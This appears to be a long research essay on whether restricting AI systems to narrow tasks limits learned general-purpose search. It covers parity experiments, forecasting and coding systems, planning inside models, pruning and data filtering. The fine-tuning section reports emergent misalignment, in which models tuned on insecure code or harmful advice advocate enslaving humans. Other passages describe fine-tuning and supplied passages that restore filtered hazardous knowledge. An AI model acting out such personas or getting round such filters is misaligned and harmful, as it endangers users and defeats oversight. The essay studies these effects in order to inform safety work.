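*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) used a problem based on parity. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 contain three ones, so their parity is 1, and changing any one of them would make it 0.

Each network received 64 bits and four extra bits that acted as switches. Each switch corresponded to four fixed positions among the 64, and no two switches shared a position. The network had to output the parity of a switch's four bits when only that switch was on, and the parity of all 16 bits when all four were on. It had to learn from examples which positions belonged to which switch.

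Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the 16-bit task. Of these, 27 learned the 16-bit task within two billion examples, and they typically needed no more than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time, since the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. Partial progress therefore gives gradient descent almost no signal. The number of possible sets also grows quickly, from about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64 to about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

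The four-bit tasks are small enough to learn directly, and a network can then reuse the results. If an early layer computes the parity of each group of four, a later layer only has to combine four numbers. For example, if the groups have parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, the parity of those four results is 1, which is also the parity of all 16 bits.

Networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) learned the 16-bit task faster and more often than networks with one, which succeeded in 19 of 40 runs. Widening the single layer to give both designs about the same number of weights didn't help, so the extra layer seems to matter. But reusing results from the easier tasks can't be the whole explanation, because networks with one hidden layer also learned faster with those tasks than without them, and they had no second hidden layer in which to combine the results.

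The mixture that worked was still narrow by most standards, since all five of its tasks involved parity. A developer who wants a strong narrow system may therefore need to train it on the simpler skills its job depends on, but not on everything. But Michaud and colleagues knew what those skills were because they had designed the task. Nobody has a list of those skills for diagnosing illness or writing software. Broad pretraining probably covers most of the necessary skills without anyone having to identify them.

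Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. Parity is an extreme case, because in most tasks a partly correct method is better than none. They also point out that developers can train good specialised models in many domains using only data from the domain itself. Their example is self-driving cars, which don't need the broad collection of text that language models learn from.

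### Proteins, weather and driving

In 2020 AlphaFold won the main international contest in predicting protein structures by a wide margin. Its developers had trained it on protein structures and sequences, with no general text.

Weather forecasting is a more recent success for specialised systems. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained only on four decades of global atmospheric records and a database of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. It consists of four networks with about 180 million weights each. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its forecasts of a storm's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system, the European weather centre's ensemble. The model also predicted wind speeds better than a physics-based model built specially for hurricanes.

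DeepMind's model has kept this lead in live use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to September 6, the model's track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana.

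These comparisons included physics simulations and human forecasters but no general-purpose AI models. The results show that a narrow system can be the best one available, but they leave open whether being narrow reduces its capability.

A broader mixture of data helped within weather forecasting. Alet and colleagues trained the same networks on global weather and on the cyclone database, and each kind of data improved performance on the other. The cyclone database is only about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data, so a network trained on cyclones alone would have had very little to learn from. Ordinary weather may help in the same way as the four-bit tasks, by teaching a network how air moves before it has to predict a hurricane. *WeatherNext 3* describes a newer forecasting model that also learns from satellite and weather-station data.

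Driving is harder to classify. Waymo's robotaxi service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Over that distance they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on whether one counts crashes that set off an airbag, caused any injury or caused a serious injury.

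However, part of Waymo's system comes from a general model. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions, and a second that is a vision-language model, which handles images and text. Waymo trained the second using Google's general model Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving, so that it could apply Gemini's knowledge of the world to rare situations. A leading company in the field has thus chosen to include such knowledge, though Michaud and colleagues may still be right that a car can drive without it.

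The general component can't drive alone either. Waymo (2026) found that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness. The same might be true for other robots that have to react quickly, but a robot that sorts laundry could wait for a slower model.

### Programming and mathematics

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system specialised for programming contests with a later general one. Both come from a line of language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI made the specialised system, o1-ioi, from the first of these models, o1, which was general. It trained o1 further on programming and added a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. Engineers designed this procedure for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.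 The procedure split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups.

The later general model, o3, had much more reinforcement learning and no such procedure. The table shows their ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
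| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Most of the gain from specialising came from the hand-designed procedure, and the next general model outperformed the full specialised system. The IOI results were similar. In the live 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit, which was above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The specialised system reached that threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

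This is weak evidence about narrow training, because o1-ioi was a general model with additions. It built on o1, and only the last stage of its training concentrated on programming. The newer model also benefited from more computation. The comparison does show that a developer can quickly lose the benefit of specialised engineering when general models are improving.

The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 also bears on Drexler's suggestion that a system with access to a good outside tool has less reason to develop the same ability internally. The selection procedure in o1-ioi was such a tool, written by people who could inspect every step. OpenAI got better results with o3 by leaving the procedure out and letting training produce a substitute. When o3 can't easily verify an answer, it often writes a second program that is slow but simple and compares the two programs' outputs, a strategy that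 no engineer designed for it.

Some teams still use hand-designed procedures. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by generating, grouping and ranking many programs from gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model specialised for the 2026 contest. Its developers also started with a language model and trained it further on programming problems. Neither team built its competitive system from a network trained only on programming.

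Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of the general-purpose model Gemini scored 35, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The contrast between narrow and general systems is again imperfect, because AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and this version of Gemini had extra training in mathematics. Michaud and colleagues observe that developers who want a model for one subject usually fine-tune a general one.

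### Where narrowness is cheap

The successful narrow systems had plenty of data from their own domain and a clear way to score results. Weather services have recorded the atmosphere for decades, and every forecast can be compared with what happened. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, and the rules determine who won.

But programming contests also have large collections of problems and automatic scoring, so these two advantages don't explain why general models lead there. A better explanation is that contest problems require outside knowledge. A weather model turns numbers into numbers of the same kind. A contest problem is described in writing, and solving it requires understanding the text, recognising which known methods might apply and writing a working program. A developer starting from scratch would first have to teach the network to read, which takes much broader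 data than a collection of contest problems.

Driving falls between the two. Most of what a driver does depends on the positions and speeds of nearby objects, which a company can record in huge quantities. Occasionally it depends on something else, such as what a police officer's gesture means, and then knowledge from outside driving becomes useful.

If this explanation is right, restricting a system to one task reduces its capability least in domains where learned search was unlikely to develop anyway. Predicting the weather or the shape of a protein doesn't involve choosing actions, so there was never much reason to expect those networks to learn to plan. In programming and mathematics, it helps to try an approach, check it and try another, and developers have relied on broad pretraining in these domains. Chess is the main exception, because networks trained only on chess play extremely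 well but also learn to look ahead, as the experiments on Leela showed.

### Performance in unusual cases

A narrow system can do well on average and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Record-breaking weather is a good test of this, because a record temperature is outside the range of the training data.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2020 that broke records set between 1979 and 2017, the period the AI models were trained on. They found 162,751 heat records, counting each place and time separately. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better overall than a leading physics-based model, but all of them did worse than that model on the records. The more a temperature exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI models mostly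 interpolate between past weather patterns, while a physics-based model uses equations that still hold in new conditions.

This looked like a serious drawback of learning from limited data, but the test may account for much of it. The AI models in that study each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the best forecast by that measure is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 44 degrees. The best single forecast is 40, and if the temperature reaches 44, it will be four degrees too low. A test that includes only record-breaking days selects the days on which the average was too low.

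Wessel and colleagues instead tested AI systems that produce many possible forecasts. In 2022, 39% to 45% of heat records exceeded every forecast from the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead it forecast. For DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's figure to 9% to 16%, but the AI systems still had better overall scores for forecasting extreme heat.

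These records were defined relative to the years 1979 to 2017. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline that ran to 2021, the last year of WeatherNext 2's training data. The AI systems kept their advantage for heat and cold. For heat, it grew as temperatures further exceeded the old record, partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank.

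Whether AI or physics-based models appear better at forecasting extremes also depends on the scoring method. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models typically do better when a test includes only extreme events that happened, and AI models generally do better when the test penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. Both types of model contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted them.

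Narrow weather models do seem to have one real weakness, in predicting a storm's strongest winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a DeepMind model located storms better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. Alet and colleagues trace this kind of error to atmospheric data too coarse to show a storm's peak winds. They greatly reduced it by adding the cyclone database, which made the data more varied but still only about weather.

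Variety within the domain may also explain why these systems can handle new events. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, a "gray swan", meaning an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Zhang and colleagues note that one AI model predicted this rain well, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned from similar storms in other regions. A model trained only on Gulf weather would probably have done worse. Developers can therefore restrict a system to one subject and keep it fairly robust, provided that they don't also restrict the range of situations within that subject. However, in the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, that range creates pressure towards search.

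Driving records may not be varied enough. Many companies build their simulators using only data from their own cars, and Waymo (2026) argues that such simulators learn from limited experience. Waymo built its own on Genie 3, a general model trained on a very large and diverse set of videos, so that it could generate situations its cars had never encountered. Waymo gives this as the reason for its design but doesn't measure how a purely narrow system would compare. The design suggests a compromise in which a broad model generates unusual scenes, but the network in the car trains only on driving. That network would have no general knowledge to misuse, although the extra variety might still encourage search within driving.

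### The cost of building many systems

Even if every narrow system matched a general one at its own job, someone would have to build each of them. OpenAI's engineers had to design o1-ioi's selection procedure and tune it on problems from earlier contests, and that procedure would be no use for writing legal contracts. The cyclone model depended on a database that experts had compiled over decades, and most jobs have no similar database.

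As a made-up example, suppose a general model takes 100 units of resources to train and one more to adapt to each job, while each job's narrow system takes five units to train from scratch. For ten jobs, the general approach takes 110 units and the narrow approach takes 50. The totals are equal at 25 jobs. For 100 jobs, the general approach takes 200 units and the narrow approach takes 500.

In practice, the cost comparison is usually worse for narrow systems because another company has already paid for the general model. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis must then choose between adapting that model for one unit of cost, plus whatever its owner charges, and building a narrow system for five units. Task restriction would be much easier to adopt if general models were unavailable or subject to heavy liability, as Anthony Aguirre proposes.

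A narrow system can be far cheaper to run because its network can be small. Each of the cyclone model's networks has about 180 million weights, while gpt-oss-120b has around 120 billion, though they do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency. Michaud and colleagues give lower running costs as a reason to want narrow systems, since a general model used for programming also contains a great deal of knowledge that programming never requires. For a job that a system does billions of times, the savings could outweigh a higher development cost. They matter much less for the many small jobs that each come up rarely, which a collection of services would also need to cover.

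### Separate skills or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes general models capable. One possibility is that a general model has learned many different mechanisms, each suited to particular tasks. A narrow system could then in principle do its job just as well, because it would need only the relevant mechanisms. Alternatively, intelligence may come mostly from a single algorithm that a model applies to everything. Narrow systems as strong as general ones might then be very hard to build, because every task would depend mostly on that same algorithm.

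The success of narrow weather models is compatible with both possibilities, because forecasting may not use whatever general algorithm there is. The parity experiment suggests something in between. The 16-bit skill was separate from the four-bit skills but depended on them, so a network could specialise only after learning a small group of related tasks. If real skills form groups like this, how much capability a narrow system gives up depends on how large the groups are. Weather forecasting seems to need only skills that can be learned from weather data, while programming seems to need reading and a good deal of general reasoning.

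If general ability comes from a unified algorithm, general-purpose search is plausibly a large part of it, since it would let a system handle problems unlike any in its training. Preventing that search would then improve safety but remove much of what makes general models useful. If general ability is instead a collection of separate skills, narrow training should sacrifice much less capability, but general models would also contain less general-purpose search for it to prevent.

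## Whether pretraining on broad data already defeats the restriction

Most developers who want a system for one subject start from a language model already trained on text about nearly everything. If broad training produces general-purpose search, a restriction that begins after pretraining comes too late unless developers can remove the search.

### Predicting what people write

Pretraining nominally has one task, but predicting the next token of a court judgment, a repair manual and a chess game record takes different skills. These skills overlap, so pretraining rewards fewer separate policies than there are documents, though probably still far more than any set of tasks a developer would choose for a narrow system.

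Pretraining text adds another source of pressure toward learned search, because people plan what they write. The writer of a legal letter or a detective novel has an end in mind, and the later words depend on it. The human-modelling argument, that a network may become an optimizer by modelling people, therefore applies to nearly all the text in pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people might even require running something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives".

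However, predicting the next word of a plan is easier than making the plan, because the author has already done the planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) discusses a related reason to expect little planning from pretraining. Suppose a sentence describes someone as "an accountant". A model that doesn't think ahead may predict "a" and lose a little accuracy, but in training it then receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

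### Signs of planning inside language models

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. In 2025, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a first line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, report that features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

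This resembles search in John Wentworth's broad sense, since the model seems to have started with the tightest constraint, the rhyme, and written the rest of the line to fit it.

Smaller models that anyone can download mostly don't work this way. Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and suppressing it removed that word, changed the next word, and changed at least one word between the two. No feature passed this test for the couplet. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word.

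The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote programs. One problem asked it to sort a list of pairs by their second elements. A correct sort command contains a comma followed by an instruction that ends in "1", Python's index for the second element. A feature for "1" was already active just before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On other tasks, and even at neighbouring words within one task, the model chose each word only when it got there.

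In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. They took a model's internal state at the line break of one couplet and inserted it into another couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the inserted rhyme in up to 63% of samples. It had almost no effect in the other models, although a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break in the larger ones. All of these other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that signs of planning in two models fell drastically with distance.

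Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if the word it has chosen also shapes the words before it. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where the answer required it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely. The models did worse on couplets. Altering features for the rhyme made the larger models end the line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models represented a rhyme in advance without adjusting the earlier words to fit it.

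Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks. This is evidence against a single general-purpose planner in models of this size. It is weaker evidence about the leading systems of late 2026, because planning was more common in larger Qwen-3 models. But size isn't the only factor. In Ma and Rui's experiments, the model with 70 billion weights did not plan at the line break, while a smaller one did.

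Later training may matter more than pretraining. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own earlier words, right or wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on a model to plan. Nainani and colleagues found that at least one small model, Gemma-2-2B, already planned after pretraining alone, though less effectively than after it was trained to follow instructions.

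All these experiments concern planning inside the network. A model can also search in writing, by proposing an approach, testing it and going back, even if the network plans only a few words ahead at any moment. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models much more if they already tended to check their work, backtrack, set subgoals and reason backwards from the target. A Llama model at first improved less than a Qwen model, but it improved about as much after further training on pretraining text selected for these habits. This kind of search can therefore start from habits that a model learns from human writing.

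### Fine-tuning on one task

Fine-tuning a language model on one subject changes its behavior but usually leaves its other abilities in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compared fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around capabilities that a little more fine-tuning can revive.

Narrow fine-tuning can even change a model's behaviour on subjects that the new data never mentions. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in a 2025 paper, by fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice about matters unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

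Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four open models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned other copies on good advice from the same field. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions 30 times each and used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training on harmful advice.

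| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

The copies trained on good advice gave at most one misaligned answer in 240, so the content of the data, rather than its narrowness, caused the change. A larger model was no more resistant. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, also found the effect in reinforcement learning and in models without safety training.

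The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to portray many kinds of characters, including villains. A villain would give harmful advice, so training on such advice strengthens the features for villainous characters, which then affect the model's answers on other subjects. Vetter and colleagues tested this by amplifying one feature in a well-behaved copy of Gemma 3 27B. The copy gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, although it had not been trained on harmful advice.

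They also searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did, so the form of the data evidently matters as well as its subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps to predict where it will appear. This too suggests that the effect depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

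A narrow fine-tuning dataset therefore doesn't produce a narrow system. A network trained from scratch on 5,400 pieces of medical advice would have learned nothing about tyrants, so the harmful examples could not lead it to imitate one. But emergent misalignment is not evidence of search, since a model can imitate a villain using only heuristics. It is also easy to reverse. The OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour with small amounts of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects. Developers can therefore change a general model easily by fine-tuning it, but so can anyone else with the access to do so.

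### Cutting a general model down

A developer could try pruning a general model, which means deleting the parts that a job doesn't need, instead of retraining it. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion weights, to make a smaller model that only had to predict Python code. They estimated how much the error on Python would change without each neuron, removed the neurons that seemed to matter least, and trained what was left on more Python.

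They compared this with training a new network on Python in the ordinary way, and with distillation, in which a new small network learns to copy the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model was much better than a network trained either way. They call this result tentative because they had not fully tuned each method. Still, it is a problem for task restriction, because the most efficient of the three ways to get a small Python model began with broad pretraining.

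This would matter less if pruning left only the model's Python abilities. But after moderate retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important, so the method had apparently not found a separate set of Python neurons. Michaud and colleagues also tested their pruned models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show how many other abilities survived.

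They tested this in small networks trained on two unrelated groups of parity tasks, the bit-counting problems described in the previous section. They pruned each network as far as they could while preserving its performance on one group. With a little retraining, the pruned networks could often recover part of their performance on the other group too, though this varied greatly with the random starting weights.

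A different penalty during training solved the problem in these networks. For each neuron, the penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5. The sum over all neurons pushes whole neurons to zero instead of making every weight slightly smaller. After further training on the wanted tasks with this penalty, pruning removed the unwanted skill so thoroughly that retraining on the wanted tasks no longer brought any of it back. In the language model, the same penalty made pruning less damaging but slightly worsened the predictions, and pruning without it was more efficient overall. Nobody has shown that the penalty makes a language model forget general skills.

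Even perfect pruning would keep whatever the target task uses. Gemma-2-2B planned ahead when it wrote the sort command, so a model pruned to keep its programming skill might keep that planning too. Finding out whether such planning would work outside programming would require tests on other tasks.

Distillation is closer to task restriction because the small network starts with fresh weights and can train only on the chosen subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite a finding that networks distilled from a model that had unlearned a subject can match networks trained only on harmless data. However, Vetter and colleagues cite evidence that a model's traits can spread through seemingly unrelated data. A developer who distils a general model into a narrow one therefore can't assume that only the intended skill transfers.

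### Filtering the data before pretraining

Developers don't have to remove an ability that a model never learns. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which was about 8% of documents. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, for the last part of training, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

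On a test where models judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance at this kind of biology. They showed no apparent loss in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

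Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, partly because a few words can teach a model more than one might expect. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

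Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, replacing the tokens was equivalent to dividing the computation by more than 7,000, and removing whole documents to dividing it by about 30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but did no noticeably worse on questions about biology, other sciences or the humanities.

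Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, judge that filtering training data shows promise. They think it may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as helping with weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text. They also warn that finding every harmful passage in such large datasets is hard, and that restricting abilities can conflict with commercial aims because many abilities have both good and bad uses.

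These experiments support part of the case for restricting training. What a developer leaves out of pretraining can stay out despite considerable efforts to add it back, unlike abilities that a developer tries to suppress later. But the filters removed material on particular subjects, whereas task restriction is meant to keep a model from learning a procedure, general-purpose search.

### Whether a filter removes search or only knowledge

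O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The models had lost facts but could still read an unfamiliar text and use it. An agent with a search engine could therefore make up for much of what the filter had removed. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, did stop models from using such passages. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

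*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) helps explain why facts are easier to remove than procedures. Ruis and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question. For mathematical questions of the same type, the same documents tended to matter, and many of them demonstrated a method with formulas or code. Removing the few documents that contain a fact can remove the fact. But a method such as trying an option and going back when it fails appears in writing about almost every subject, so a filter for medicine or virology would leave most examples of it in place. The mathematical tasks were simple, however, and the study did not cover planning.

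O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from what they call propensities, such as toxicity. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for tendencies a model can show without such knowledge. A habit of searching for solutions seems closer to a propensity in this respect.

A developer could instead filter by behaviour and remove passages in which people check their work, backtrack or set subgoals. The Countdown experiments suggest that this might weaken search in written reasoning, since adding such passages strengthened it. But the filter would have to remove mathematical proofs, discussions of faulty programs and much fiction, and the model would probably become much less useful. The filtering would also be easy to undo, since in the same experiments a small amount of fine-tuning gave these habits to models that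 had lacked them. An attacker who wants to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology needs specialised data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect could be the main obstacle, whereas examples of people solving problems are available everywhere.

### Training on data without a subject

If general skills come from the structure of data rather than its subject, data with no subject should teach some of them. Researchers have tested this with cellular automata. A simple one is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, with a rule for producing the next row. The rule might set a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. The row 00100 then becomes 01010, then 10001. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a training task in which the model receives several sequences of rows that start differently but follow the same rule, and has to infer the rule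 to predict what comes next.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used a more complex version, in which a neural network serves as the rule. Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights trained first on these patterns and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The first stage lowered their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 6% and let them learn up to 1.6 times as fast. It also modestly improved their results on reasoning tests, including school mathematics problems. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that data generated by simple algorithms and cellular automata helped with language, code and informal mathematics, and that the benefits lasted through later fine-tuning. The paper suggests that such data may teach mechanisms that work for any type of data.

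Data can therefore be extremely narrow in subject and still teach skills that are useful elsewhere. This is a further problem for proposals such as Evan Hubinger's STEM AI, which restrict the subject of the training data but not the variety of problems.

But the improvements were small, and neither paper shows that the transferred skill was search. Inferring a rule from examples is in-context learning, which doesn't require comparing possible actions. The automata also followed many different rules, and a network that had seen only a few might have memorized them, as in the experiments on diversity thresholds. These results are a reason not to rely on a narrow subject, but they aren't evidence against limiting the number of tasks.

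### Training from scratch on domain data

Defenders of task restriction can reply that all these difficulties come from pretraining on broad data. Networks such as AlphaFold and the cyclone model never trained on general text, so they have no villainous personas for fine-tuning to bring out, and they can't read a passage about an unfamiliar subject.

I think this is a good reply for systems that learn from measurements. It is weaker when the task involves language. The Python models that Michaud and colleagues trained from scratch needed much more data to match the pruned one.

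Data from a single domain can also record the decisions of people who plan. A medical record shows a doctor ordering a test, ruling out a disease and changing the treatment. To predict the next entry, a network has to predict the decision of someone who is working towards a diagnosis, so the human-modelling argument applies even if the network trains only on medicine. Similarly, the chess network Leela learned to imitate moves that a tree search had chosen. A weather model is a much safer case than a medical one, although both cover a single subject, because air pressure readings don't record anyone's decisions.

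Researchers can test whether training on measurements also teaches transferable skills. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* describes a design in which a model trains first on grammars, cellular automata, music or protein sequences, and then on language. If a model trained first on proteins learned language faster than one with no earlier training, some of what it had learned from the proteins would apply beyond them. Researchers would still have to look inside the network to find out whether this included any search.

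Pretraining other networks on broad data doesn't defeat the restriction for a developer who starts from scratch. But a customer or regulator would need a record of everything the network had learned from, including any model it started from or learned to copy, to confirm that the system was narrow in this way.
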